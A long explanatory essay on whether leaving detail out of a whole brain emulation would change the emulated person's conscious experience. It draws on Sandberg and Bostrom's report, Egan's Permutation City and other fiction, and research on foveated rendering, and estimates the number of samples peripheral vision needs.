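# Level of detail in emulated minds: does simplifying the simulation change conscious experience?

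## What is an emulated mind, and where can detail be left out?

An emulated mind is a person's brain running as a computer model, usually with a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Researchers call making one whole brain emulation, and science fiction usually calls it uploading. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic method: scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on hardware so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain.

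Such a model would need an enormous amount of computing, much of which might make no difference that the person could notice. Whoever runs the simulation could leave out details such as the wood grain of a door at the edge of the person's vision. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) includes shortcuts of this kind. The question is whether they would change what the emulated person experiences, or even end her experience.

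### Emulation and imitation

A computer program can resemble a person by producing the same sort of behaviour through any means that work, or by producing it through the same internal steps as the person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom call the first a simulation and the second an emulation, and they define both formally. Suppose the original system has a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$, so that $x(t+1)=f(I,x(t))$, and its output is $O(t)=g(x(t))$. A model with state $X$ and rule $F$ simulates the original if, given the same inputs and a closely matching starting state, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

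No model of a brain could meet this standard exactly for long. Even a system of three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. But people can think despite the noise in their brains. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves in a way the original brain might have.

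Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, draw the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the diarist's brain state. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

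Terminology varies across the literature. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, uses "emulator" for a model trained only to predict recorded brain activity and behaviour, with no explicit account of the mechanism, and conjectures that a good enough one might have conscious states. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, such a model would count as an emulation only if training had led it to reproduce the brain's own dynamics, which Mitelut thinks may happen implicitly. "Simulated" is also used in its everyday sense, for any computed stand-in, as in "simulated room" and "simulated body".

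### Conscious experience and function

Conscious experience is what it is like to see, feel or think something, such as how a lemon tastes to someone, as distinct from her ability to pick out lemons by taste. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish experience from ability in their success criteria. An "individual brain emulation" has activity characteristic of one particular brain and retains most of its memories and skills. A "mind emulation" also has the kind of subjective mental states that the original brain would have produced. They set the second criterion aside as too poorly understood to work with, and Zanichelli and colleagues also exclude consciousness from their survey. The engineering literature covers how one might build an emulation, but mostly not whether the emulation would have conscious experience.

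The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that something is a pain, a thought or any other mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. On a simple version of this view, a state is pain, whether in nerve tissue or silicon, if it tends to result from bodily injury and to cause anxiety, wincing and the belief that something is wrong with the body.

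The physicist Adrian Kent, however, points out that if functionalism is false, an emulation could capture everything relevant to human behaviour and still not be conscious. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), he adds that nobody has firm facts about consciousness that would settle the question.

To judge a simplification, a functionalist needs a more exact notion of sameness. Two parts are functionally equivalent if the same inputs always lead them to give the same outputs and enter the same next states. The grain is the scale at which they have to match, such as the whole person, a brain region, a single neuron or a molecule. Two calculators with different circuits are equivalent at the grain of keys and display, but not at the grain of transistors. Similarly, a program could match everything a person says and does even if nothing inside it corresponded to her neurons.

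### The four layers

Level of detail means how finely the computer works out some part of a simulation. The phrase comes from computer graphics, where programmers give distant objects simpler models than near ones. Different parts of the same simulation can have different levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom compare this to emulating an old computer. The new machine can do arithmetic its own way and still get the right result, but it may have to model the old machine's electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect.

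Their design for an emulated person has three connected programs, for the brain, the body and the environment, with control software around them that they call the "exoself", a term borrowed from Egan. Separating the sense organs from the rest of the body is useful because much of the argument concerns vision. This gives four layers where detail could be left out: the brain, the sense organs, the rest of the body and the environment.

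A simulation can leave out details of the surroundings that nobody is observing. For example, it doesn't need to compute the cups in a closed kitchen cupboard until somebody opens the door. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate environment, which gives the brain model enough input to function, from a convincing one, which the person could hardly tell from reality. Even a convincing environment need not be accurate. They cite an experiment in which people accepted 20% changes in the length of objects when they were not attending directly, and 3% changes when they were.

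Climbing stairs makes a person short of breath, and a computer could reproduce this without simulating every cell in the lungs. Relatively simple models already calculate blood oxygen accurately, and Sandberg and Bostrom think one of these might be enough to link exertion to the state of the brain. Simplifying the spinal cord could do more harm, because the cord helps with standing and stepping, and it learns. If a brain model were attached to a generic cord, the emulated person might be practically paralysed for what felt like months, until the two had adapted to each other. The cord has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so there would be little reason to simplify it.

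The sense organs turn events in the world and the body into nerve signals. When someone turns her head, fluid moves in the canals of her inner ear, which contributes to her sense of balance. A model could treat this flow as smooth and uniform and ignore finer motion. For the eye, a program could compute only the light needed as input to the retina's receptors, with higher resolution for the fovea, the small central area of sharp vision, than for the rest of the visual field.

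Long-term memory, such as remembering a name the next day, depends on changes in synapses, the junctions between neurons. About 200 chemical species take part in those changes, but much of this chemistry may consist of redundant ways of performing a few basic functions. If so, a model could reproduce those functions and leave out most of the chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a model that left out the synaptic changes themselves would produce a severely confused mind, unable to form new memories.

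How much detail a brain model can leave out is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their report, most participants favoured a level between the fourth, which models networks of spiking neurons, and the sixth, which adds chemical concentrations inside small compartments of each cell.

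All such estimates assume scale separation, meaning that above some scale, processes don't depend on the details of smaller ones. Lasers have this property, since one can predict how the light builds up without following each atom, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this way, whole brain emulation is not feasible. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved whether a faithful emulation would need to include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or even individual molecules, and how much of the body it would need to include.

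"Periphery" can mean the edge of the visual field, but it can also mean everything outside the brain, as when Sandberg and Bostrom call the retina a "peripheral system". The fovea is peripheral only in the second sense, because it is part of the retina but serves the centre of vision. Seeing something out of the corner of one's eye also involves the brain as much as looking straight at it does. It is clearer to say "visual periphery" for the part of the visual field outside the fovea's reach, and "outer layers" for the surroundings, body and sense organs. An argument that the outer layers do not matter for experience does not show that the visual periphery does not matter.

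### Three kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is any replacement of a detailed computation by a cheaper one. For the question of experience, the layer in which it occurs is less important than what it does to the brain model and to the signals that enter it. On that basis there are three kinds:

- An input-preserving shortcut simplifies the world, the body or the sense organs but leaves the signals entering the brain model the same, to within the brain's own noise. For example, the computer treats a wall behind the person as a flat colour while she is looking the other way.
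- An unnoticed shortcut does change those signals, although the person does not notice in ordinary use. For example, the computer removes colour from the edge of her vision.
- An internal shortcut simplifies the brain model itself. For example, the computer replaces a detailed model of a neuron with a simpler formula.

A real wall reflects light into the rest of the room, so the flat colour that replaces it has to be the right one, or the objects in front of her will have the wrong tint. The computer also has to add the cracks and stains before she turns round. A shortcut preserves her input only if, whatever she does next, she receives the same input as she would from a detailed simulation.

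Removing colour from the edge of her vision is different in principle, even if she never remarks on it. Signals that would have differed between a red coat and a green one no longer do, so her brain model receives less information than her brain would have. Her not noticing is a fact about her attention, memory and judgement, and it leaves open whether her experience changed. The stretched and shrunken objects in Sandberg and Bostrom's example belong in this category too, although they are features of her surroundings, not of her eyes.

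Replacing neurons with simpler models goes further, since it changes the cells that receive outside signals rather than the signals themselves. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard detailed description of a nerve impulse, track the electric currents through the cell's membrane and take about 1,200 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. A formula that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003 takes 13 and leaves out the membrane currents, but still reproduces a wide range of the firing patterns of real neurons. The two may be close to equivalent at the level of the neuron, though they are plainly not at the level of the molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the formula as a possible shortcut, provided the omitted biophysics does not affect things that matter to the network, such as the exact timing of spikes.

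The classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the brain. The retina is hard to classify because it contains layers of neurons that process the image before anything reaches the optic nerve. A simulated retina that takes less computation but sends the same signals down the nerve is input-preserving if the brain model begins at the optic nerve, but an internal shortcut if the retina counts as part of the brain.

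### Three possible verdicts

Suppose an emulated person's visual periphery has lost its colour and she hasn't noticed. Her experience may be the same as before, because she never experienced colour there. It may contain less colour than it did, without her noticing the change. Or experience may have disappeared, either from that region of her visual field or, in the most serious case, entirely, so that the emulation goes on talking and acting without experiencing anything.

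Kent separates the last two possibilities, which people who worry about emulation often treat as one. He allows that either the existence or the type of a consciousness might depend on what it runs on as well as on how it is organised. He also asks whether one of two beings with the same experiences could have a "thicker" consciousness than the other, though he notes that there is no agreement on whether the question is meaningful. If it is, a thinner consciousness would count as different experience rather than no experience.

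Someone might deny that an emulation has experience because they think no computer could be conscious, or because they think the simulation leaves out something that experience requires. On the first view, the level of detail doesn't matter. The dispute about shortcuts is among people who grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a fully detailed emulation would be conscious, but disagree about what can be left out. For them, an input-preserving shortcut should be an easy case if experience depends only on what goes on in the brain, while the other two kinds of shortcut are harder.

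Nobody has emulated a human brain, so we can't yet ask an emulated person about her experience, and it isn't obvious that her answer would settle the matter. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project whose feasibility is in some doubt and whose scientists still have five years of data to collect. For now, the case for any of the three verdicts has to rest on philosophical argument and indirect evidence, such as experiments on how much ordinary people see out of the corners of their eyes.

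## How do Permutation City and other stories frame the question?

Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) opens in June 2045. Paul Durham wakes up in Sydney, watches dust drifting through a patch of sunlight, and then remembers that technicians have scanned his brain. He is an emulation, or "Copy" in the novel's terms. The original Durham is outside the computer, running the Copy as an experiment. He has made four other Copies, and all of them shut themselves down within fifteen subjective minutes of waking.

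The fifth Copy, whom Egan calls Paul, tries to do the same. Software standards require every simulation to include an exit, which in this one looks like a parachute. But the release lever comes away in his hand, and inside the pack he finds a note from Durham, who has had the exit disabled. Unable to leave, Paul showers, eats breakfast and goes for a walk. He knows how the software works, and he keeps noticing its shortcuts.

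### The shortcuts in Paul's world

The software determines what it needs to compute by tracing imaginary light rays backwards from the rods and cones, the light-sensitive cells of Paul's simulated retinas, out into the room. It computes a lot of detail near the centre of his vision and much less towards the edge.

Whether this preserves his input depends on how much detail the computer leaves out, and Egan's description suggests several standards. Since the rays start from individual cells, the computer might calculate whatever light those cells would pick up, which would be an input-preserving shortcut. But Egan also writes that everything is as finely resolved "as it needed to be to fool him". By that standard, the computer could take an unnoticed shortcut, such as leaving the pattern off a rug at the edge of Paul's vision, even if his eyes would have picked it up, as long as he didn't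 notice it was missing. Egan also credits "the spotlight of his attention" with making the room convincing. People can look straight at a page while thinking about something else, so a computer that followed attention instead of gaze might simplify even the centre of vision.

One of the posters in the room is Hieronymus Bosch's *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. When Paul turns his back on it, the computer replaces it with a single grey rectangle of the same average reflectance, because the poster still affects the light in the room. This preserves Paul's sensory input only if the error in the light is small enough. Egan doesn't say how large the error is, but he writes that the software rarely goes beyond the crudest approximation for things out of sight.

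In *Permutation City*, Paul's muesli tastes exactly like muesli, but no simulated molecules dissolve in his mouth. The computer uses rules of thumb for chewing and saliva, and keeps a rough tally of the nutrients in each small parcel of saliva and, later, of gastric juice. Those figures feed into models of the cells that line his intestine, which pass the nutrients into his simulated blood. Paul would say the same about the taste whether this shortcut is input-preserving or merely unnoticed, so his report can't distinguish the two.

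Paul then cuts his forearm with a vegetable knife and flicks some blood onto the sink. He wonders whether the blood cells will die off slowly, or whether the software has already handed the drops to a general physics program too crude to represent cells. Either way he sees red drops, so his sensory input is the same unless he looks at one under a microscope. The software would then have to produce cells in the right state of decay, or he would find out that the blood had been simplified.

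The city outside Paul's bedroom is a recording with some touching up. It looks flawless from the window, and as long as he only looks, it can send his eyes the same light as a simulated city would. Then he goes downstairs and touches it. He rides on an old woman's back, and her clothes, skin and hair all feel as hard as steel and neither warm nor cold. He kicks a door as hard as he can without marking the paint. At the corner of the block, the pavement slides backwards under his feet like a treadmill, and when he tries to jump over that stretch, his forward motion disappears. The recording is complete only for viewpoints inside a limited zone, and beyond it his view of the city would become distorted and eventually fade to black.

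These shortcuts change Paul's input, but he notices them at once, so they belong to none of the three kinds. His experience of the old woman's sleeve is plainly different from what it would have been in Sydney, but he is still fully conscious. Any change of scene changes what someone experiences. The harder question is whether a shortcut could take something away from someone's experience without their noticing.

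Paul also produces no urine or faeces. Some Copies keep these functions, but he chose to do without, and the software stops tracking the waste long before it reaches his bladder or bowel. He will presumably never feel a full bladder again, so his choice changes the signals entering his brain.

### Shortcuts inside the brain model

The prologue's clearest internal shortcut is its simulation of coffee's effects. The software models Paul's neurons in more detail than anything else, and it includes every caffeine receptor that each neuron had at the time of the scan, "in a simplified, but functionally equivalent, form". Equivalence for individual receptors is a demanding standard, but Paul's evidence is that coffee makes him feel alert and slightly detached, as it always did. This tests only the overall effect on him, which many inaccurate receptor models could also reproduce. A real engineer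 would have to show that the receptors are equivalent, which Egan can simply state in a story.

The novel also has a Copy, Peer, whose mind has been altered in a way that does change what he feels. Ross Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, a critical study of the book, quotes a scene in which Peer pushes his fist into his chest and pulls out his heart. Some aspects of the pain are realistic, but programmed barriers stop it from having any emotional effect. Because the pain no longer causes distress, it is not functionally equivalent to ordinary pain, so a functionalist would expect Peer's experience to be different too.

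In a gentler example, a Copy named Thomas Riemann is receiving a visitor in Frankfurt. His office software could translate for him into English, using exactly the words he would have chosen, because its makers copied it from the language centres of his own brain. But Thomas prefers to use the version inside his "skull", a word Egan puts in quotation marks because both versions are programs. The visitor would hear the same sentence either way, but if the office software translated, Thomas might not experience finding the words, because his brain model would no longer be doing it.

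### What Paul notices and what he knows

Paul has known about selective rendering for decades, but living inside it disturbs him. He wants to spin round and catch the software out, although he knows he would fail. For a moment he can hardly bear to know what is happening at the edge of his vision. His view of the room remains flawless, which makes him feel worse, because he can never turn his head fast enough to see what the software is doing.

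The feeling eases after he closes his eyes for a few seconds. Later, in the shower, he looks for a visible flaw where the water meets his skin but finds none, even though the software computes his body in detail finer than a single cell and the water much more crudely. In the street, he stretches in the sun, and the physical pleasure makes him forget all about approximations.

Paul's distress therefore comes from what he believes about the simulation, not from anything he can identify as missing. Someone could feel the same unease in an ordinary room if she wrongly believed it was simulated.

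But Paul's failure to find a flaw doesn't show that his experience is unchanged. Egan writes that the simulation is convincing wherever Paul turns his gaze "(if nowhere else)". When Paul looks at something to check it, he brings it into the centre of his vision and the computer fills in the detail, so he can't find out this way what the edge of his vision was like a moment earlier. His experience there might be just as it was in his old body, or he might have lost some of it without noticing. He might have lost some if the computer does only enough to fool him, but not if it gives every receptor cell the light it would have received in a real room.

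### Why the Copies bale out

A reader might take the number of Copies who shut themselves down, or "bale out", as a sign that something is wrong with their experience. In the novel, 98% of Copies come from people who were very old or terminally ill. Even among these, 15% decide, usually within hours, that they can't face living this way. So far, every Copy of a young, healthy person has baled out.

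Copies of young people bale out much more often than Copies of old people, but nothing in the prologue suggests that their simulations are coarser, so missing detail would not explain the difference. The young do have much more to lose, because a young person's Copy has lost a life that somebody else is still enjoying, whereas an old person's Copy has escaped death. When Paul first understands his position, he thinks about Durham living in his apartment, spending his money and sleeping with his girlfriend Elizabeth.

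Thinking the surroundings might be to blame, Durham also re-ran the earlier Copies hundreds of times with changes to their world. He hoped some trick or distraction would make them want to stay, but nothing worked. As far as Paul knows, none of the Copies complained about the edges of their vision, although they spent most of their short lives shouting at Durham and told him little that was useful.

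Some of the ways of saving computation do make a Copy's life worse, however. The corridors of Paul's building are empty, and he can see the harbour but not walk to it. His brain model runs seventeen times slower than a real brain, so a relative who slowed down to spend an afternoon with him would lose half a week. He has good reason to be unhappy about being confined and isolated, but neither problem depends on how finely the wood grain on his furniture is simulated. Egan made up the percentages, so they are evidence only of how he imagined the problem.

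### Copies and the Autoverse

Egan describes the Copies in *Permutation City* as "All physiology, no physics." They run on a patchwork of rules. A specialised program for each organ, such as the liver or thyroid gland, reproduces how the real one behaves, but the simulation doesn't model any atoms or molecules.

He contrasts them with the Autoverse, a simulated universe with its own simplified laws of nature. The Autoverse is a three-dimensional grid of cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255. At each step, the computer calculates every cell's next number from its current number and those of its nearest neighbours, using the same simple arithmetic throughout the grid. Stable patterns form in the grid, as hurricanes do in a model of the atmosphere, and these serve as atoms. The thirty-two kinds of atom combine into molecules and even a bacterium, *A. lamberti*.

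In 2050 a programmer, Maria Deluca, is feeding this bacterium an altered version of its usual sugar. It can digest the new sugar only partway, which uses up its enzymes without benefit. The population stops growing when about 85% of the food is the altered kind, and beyond that it dies out. This result follows from the arithmetic in the grid, so nobody had to write a rule for it. A patchwork simulation would need a rule that covered the new sugar, and that rule might give the wrong answer if its designers had never considered an altered sugar. This is a weakness of rules of thumb, because functional equivalence requires a match for every possible input, and a patchwork may match only for the inputs its designers had in mind.

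The Autoverse has the opposite weakness. Its physics is so much simpler than ours that *A. lamberti* often doesn't behave like a real bacterium, and most microbiologists have no use for it. A Copy runs on improvised rules, but it resembles its human original far more closely than anything in the Autoverse resembles its counterpart in nature. So "more detail" can mean either a closer match to the original or more layers of underlying mechanism. An emulation of a particular person needs the closer match, but much of the disagreement is about whether experience also needs the extra layers.

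Even the Autoverse has a border where its laws don't hold. When Maria wants to alter a molecule by hand, the software has to move atoms in ways those laws don't allow. She considers building a pair of tiny Autoverse hands that would move the atoms lawfully, but the software would still have to break the laws to make those hands follow her gloves. Paul's skin is the same sort of border when he showers.

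Farnell thinks this contrast decides how the novel ends. Over a very long time, a different Autoverse bacterium, one of Maria's, evolves into the Lambertians, intelligent swarms of insect-like creatures who act on their world and are part of it. The Copies live among what Egan calls three-dimensional wallpaper, which surrounds them but doesn't respond to them. Eventually the Lambertians find an explanation of their universe that rules out a creator, and the Copies' universe collapses. Farnell concludes that artificial life has won and that the Copies are "non-bodies", because a computer can represent a body but apparently can't recreate the experience of having one.

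Farnell is right about the street. But Paul's body aches, gets hungry and bleeds, and Farnell notes that Paul develops a physical sense of identity. Farnell also appeals to the physicist Roger Penrose's view that consciousness needs something no algorithm can provide. If correct, that view would count against any computer emulation, however detailed, and also against the Lambertians, who run on arithmetic alone. Farnell's better argument is about interaction, since a body that can't dent a door lacks something bodies normally have. That would be a reason to simulate the street properly, but it doesn't show that Paul has no experience of it.

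### A world made from hints

Paul's room contains roughly as much detail as his eyes can use. In Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (dated to 1981 by the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*), the computer supplies far less detail and the user's mind fills in the rest. Roger Pollack, a novelist who is secretly a hacker called Mr. Slippery, is a biological human, not an emulation. Sitting in a chair in California, he attaches five electrodes to his scalp and enters the Other Plane, an imaginary landscape that represents the world's computer networks.

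As Pollack crosses a swamp, he feels the damp seeping into his boots and sweat forming on his skin. But his connection runs at only about fifty thousand baud (signal changes per second), much less than flat video would need. Vinge explains that the electrodes deliver only cues, which Pollack's imagination and subconscious turn into a swamp, much as a reader can turn a few dozen words into a complete scene. Pollack can't imagine whatever he likes, because an arbitrary interpretation would throw him back into reality. Unlike a reader, he can act on what he imagines. The swamp's stepping stones stand for routes between networks, and a wrong choice can end the trip.

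Simulating such a world for an emulated person would take very little computation. Her brain model would have to do all the imagining, though, so simplifying it would be a bad way to save more. The signals reaching her would also be nothing like those from a real swamp. The design works only if detail that the mind fills in feels the same as detail that arrives through the senses. Vinge can stipulate that it does for Pollack, but his own comparison gives a reason for doubt, since people who read about swamps don't usually feel that their feet are wet. Pollack also needs long practice and something close to self-hypnosis to get in.

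The AI researcher Marvin Minsky (1984), in his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, argues that ordinary awareness already works in a similar way. He says the parts of the mind we call self-aware are only a small portion of it, and they build their own worlds, which are far simpler than the real one. Someone looking at her dining table sees a thing to put things on, though physically it is only an enormous number of molecules. Minsky concludes that life inside a machine "could be very much the same" as life outside, because people already live in simplified worlds that their brains compute.

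If Minsky is right, a simulation can leave out the table's molecules without changing anyone's awareness, because nobody was aware of them. His argument is harder to apply to the edge of vision, because we would have to know how much of it a person's inner picture contains, and he offers no way to find out.

His argument also gives little support for simplifying the brain itself. He suspects that the brain contains perhaps a hundred different kinds of computer, and he insists that people know almost nothing about how these work, just as someone can drive a car without understanding the engine. An emulated person might therefore be unable to tell by introspection whether somebody had changed the machinery, so her report that everything felt normal would be weaker evidence than it sounds.

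### A road that stops

Daniel F. Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) concerns a company that simulates a whole city to do market research without opinion polls. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, the inhabitants are as conscious as anybody else, although they are only "the surge of biasing impulses in simulectronic circuits". They are not copies of particular brains, so they aren't emulations, but they share the problem of living in a world that somebody built with limited resources. Douglas Hall, who works on the project, gradually comes to suspect that his own world is a simulation too.

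A mailing-list post, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, reproduces the teaser from the novel's paperback edition. In the teaser, Hall is driving with a young woman into countryside he doesn't know when he brakes in terror because the road ends a hundred feet ahead.

Leaving out the rest of the road would have been an input-preserving shortcut if nobody had driven there. The omission depended on a prediction about where people would go, which Hall proved wrong by driving there. Paul meets a similar limit at the corner of his block, but he expects it and is half amused.

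Hall learns something about his surroundings, and he is certainly conscious of the missing road, since it frightens him. People can discover gaps in the world this way, by arriving at them. But if a simulator had dulled the colours at the edge of Hall's vision and he had never noticed, he could not find out by driving somewhere else.

### Simplifying the person

In Egan's *Zendegi*, the scientist Nasim simulates the parts of a finch's brain that produce song. Her early versions babble like a very young bird, but then one produces the rhythms and structure of an adult's song. She checks the model's simulated EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes on the head would pick up. It doesn't exactly match any recording from a real finch, but its statistics fall within the normal range.

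This resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that an emulation's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. But they were comparing a model with one particular brain, whereas Nasim compares hers with a population, so her result shows only that the model could pass for some finch. That may be enough for a songbird, but a person who hoped to survive as an emulation would want the model to be her, and a model of a typical human brain wouldn't help. A good match in song and EEG also doesn't show whether the simulated finch hears anything.

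Nasim later scans living people to make more lifelike characters for a virtual-reality game. For the game, a model has to satisfy the players, and it could do so while leaving out much of the scanned person, including things that person would consider essential.

The short story "Lena", by qntm, takes this further with an emulation called MMAcevedo, which other people copy and put to work. The blog post *As a friend described it*, which quotes the story's opening, gives the file sizes. The original scan took up 974.3 pebibytes, or about a billion gigabytes. Later engineers compressed it to 6.75 tebibytes without losing any data, making it nearly 150,000 times smaller. They also produced lossy versions of less than one tebibyte, which usually leave out a lot of data about the brain's state that the virtual environment can supply more easily, along with most or all of Acevedo's memories.

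Lossless compression alone shouldn't be a concern, since the computer can recover the original file exactly. The data that the environment supplies might not matter either, if the values are right. But by Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, a model without most of its memories is no longer an emulation of that individual. It might still have experiences, as people with severe amnesia do. In that case the engineers would not have ended Acevedo's experience, but they would have made it doubtful whether the one having it was still Acevedo.

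Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, interprets qntm's original theme as dehumanisation and automation. The compression fits that theme, because people who want an emulation to do their work have no use for memories that take up disk space, and the emulated person, who would miss them, has no say.

### What the author decides

Qntm wrote "Lena" from the outside, in the style of a Wikipedia article, while Egan tells the reader what Paul is thinking and feeling, which is why Paul's consciousness seems so obvious. But to rewrite the prologue on the assumption that Copies have no experience at all, one would only need to cut the sentences about how the Copy felt. The Copy would still pull the same lever, shout the same insult at Durham and make the same remarks, and nothing Durham could observe would change.

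Egan is aware of the problem. Farnell quotes a later passage in which Paul reflects that no human could have absolute proof that a Copy was sentient, but for any Copy "the truth was self-evident". But the Copy in the rewritten version would say this too. Durham's later experiments, which run the Copy's moments out of order, also have to rely on what the Copy reports.

The same goes for the edge of Paul's vision. Egan could have given him a faint sense that the room thinned out beyond his gaze, or made him lose his peripheral experience without noticing, and the software could have been the same in every version. The scene does show that a writer can describe a person living among these shortcuts in considerable detail without any obvious contradiction. That makes the idea easier to think about and helps separate Paul's dread from any flaw in what he sees. The scene doesn't show that such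 a person is possible, because a story can seem coherent when the author has skipped the difficult part. In Paul's case, that part may be the phrase "functionally equivalent", which Egan covers in one sentence about coffee.

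## How can a simulator choose what to leave out, and what does it save?

The kind of rendering that unnerves Paul in *Permutation City* exists today in a simpler form. Some virtual-reality headsets use foveated rendering, which draws a sharp picture only where the wearer is looking and a coarser one everywhere else. Jabbireddy, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Foveated Rendering*, a survey of the field, that this appeals to headset makers because only about 4% of the pixels fall on the fovea in a headset that covers 100° of the wearer's view.

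### Following the eye

A small camera in a headset photographs the eye many times a second, and software estimates from each photograph where the wearer is looking. The program then works out how sharp the picture has to be at each eccentricity, the angle from that point. It draws the picture and displays it, ideally before the eye moves on. *EyeSpy* (2026), a paper on how an attacker could infer where someone in a headset is looking, describes the usual way of varying the sharpness. The program gives the graphics chip a map of how many neighbouring pixels can share a single colour, and keeps updating the map as the eye moves.

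Doing all this in time is difficult. People look around in quick jumps called saccades, which can turn the eye at up to 900° per second. *FovealNet* (2024) divides the headset's delay into the time it takes to photograph the eye, transfer the image, estimate the gaze and draw the picture. If this delay is too long, the eye lands on a part of the scene that is still coarse. *Practical Saccade Prediction for Head-Mounted Displays* (2022) identifies the short period just after a saccade as critical.

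The brain partly suppresses vision around each saccade, for 50 to 200 milliseconds in all, which makes it easier to keep the sharp region where the eye is looking. *Towards Retina-Quality VR Video Streaming* (Hsiao, Krajancich and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments that put the longest tolerable delay at 42 to 91 milliseconds, depending on the size of the sharp region and how much the program degrades the rest. David, Lebranchu and colleagues kept the delay in their headset below 30 milliseconds in *What are the visuo-motor tendencies of omnidirectional scene free-viewing in virtual reality?* (2022), and considered this acceptable partly because of the suppression.

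Delay also reduces the saving, because the sharp region has to be larger when the eye's position is uncertain. Hsiao and colleagues built a desktop system that responded within 15 milliseconds and needed only about a fifth as much data as ordinary video compression. Errors in eye tracking have the same effect. *FovealNet* reports that trackers occasionally make large errors, and that drawing a picture takes nearly twice as long when the sharp region extends to 20° as when it extends to 5°.

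An emulation has neither problem. Its eyes are part of the program, so the simulator can look up exactly where they are pointing. It can also pause the brain model while it draws. For example, the brain model might run for one millisecond of simulated time and move the eyes slightly. The simulator would read their new position, calculate the light reaching the retinas, and then let the brain model continue. The person could never look somewhere before the picture was ready, and she wouldn't notice the wait even if one picture took an hour to draw. Pausing would be a nuisance only if she were talking to someone who wasn't paused too.

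A simulator with this much information about her eyes could save more by drawing nothing during saccades. But a real retina receives a smeared image while the eye is moving, and the suppression of that image happens largely in the brain. Leaving it out would change the signals entering the brain model, so this would be an unnoticed shortcut at best.

### Counting the samples

To estimate the saving, let $w(e)$ be the width of the finest detail a person can make out at eccentricity $e$. A common approximation is a straight line:

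$$w(e)=w_0\left(1+\frac{e}{E_2}\right)$$

Here $w_0$ is the width of the finest visible detail at the centre of vision, and $E_2$ is the eccentricity at which that width has doubled. Suppose $w_0$ is 1 arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) and $E_2$ is 2°. The finest visible detail is then 2 arcminutes wide at 2° from the centre and 26 arcminutes at 50°.

If the computer takes one sample for each square of side $w$, then a flat disc of radius $R=50°$ that is sharp all over needs $\pi R^2/w_0^2$ samples, or about 28.3 million. If the sharpness follows the formula instead, a thin ring at eccentricity $e$ needs $2\pi e\,de/w(e)^2$ samples. Adding up the rings gives

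$$N=\frac{2\pi E_2^2}{w_0^2}\left[\ln\left(1+\frac{R}{E_2}\right)+\frac{1}{1+R/E_2}-1\right]$$

which comes to about 208,000 samples, or 136 times fewer. Around 42% of them lie within 10° of the centre, in only 4% of the disc's area.

The value of $w_0$ corresponds to normal 20/20 vision, and Hsiao and colleagues use the equivalent 60 samples per degree as their standard for retina quality. The value of $E_2$ is less certain. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, uses 1° for a test in which people find the gap in a ring, which would reduce the total to about 66,800. He also discusses Stuart Anstis's measurements of how large a letter must be for people to recognise it, which imply an $E_2$ of about 1.8° and a total of about 175,000. *Fragment-Based Learning of Visual Object Categories in Non-Human Primates* enlarges its images by 2.5 arcminutes per degree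 of eccentricity. If the important detail in a letter is a fifth of its height, that rate gives an $E_2$ of 2°.

The straight line fits some parts of the visual field better than others. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* gives the smallest recognisable letter as about 0.2° high at an eccentricity of 5° and 1.3° high at 30°. A fifth of those heights is 2.4 and 15.6 arcminutes, compared with 3.5 and 16 from the formula. So the formula is about right far from the centre, but at 5° it would leave out detail that people can see. But Jabbireddy and colleagues say that beyond about 8° acuity falls more steeply than the formula implies, which would reduce the total. They also note that people see more sharply along the horizontal than the vertical, so the pattern of samples shouldn't really be circular.

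The visual field also extends past 50°, to about 107° on the outer side of each eye, according to Strasburger. But even a flat disc reaching 107° in every direction would need only about a third more samples, because the formula requires so few at the edge.

The speed-ups that Jabbireddy and colleagues collected from real systems mostly range from 1.3 to 6 times, much less than 136. Headset screens start with far fewer than 60 pixels per degree, so there is less detail to remove. The sharp region also needs a margin for delay and tracking errors. And some of the work, such as calculating where everything in the scene is, stays the same however few pixels the program draws. An emulation would avoid the first two limits but not the third.

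The formula comes from tests of what people can make out and report, so at best a person wouldn't notice that a picture with 208,000 samples is coarse. The retina takes in much more than that. It has six or seven million cones, many more rods, and about 1.2 million ganglion cells, the neurons that carry its signals to the brain.

Jabbireddy and colleagues also describe patterns that people can detect at the edge of vision but can't resolve. Someone might see that a jacket has a texture, for example, but not which way the weave runs. A program that draws only what she can resolve would make the jacket look too smooth. Some renderers add contrast to compensate. That may restore the impression of texture, but not the signals that the real jacket would have produced.

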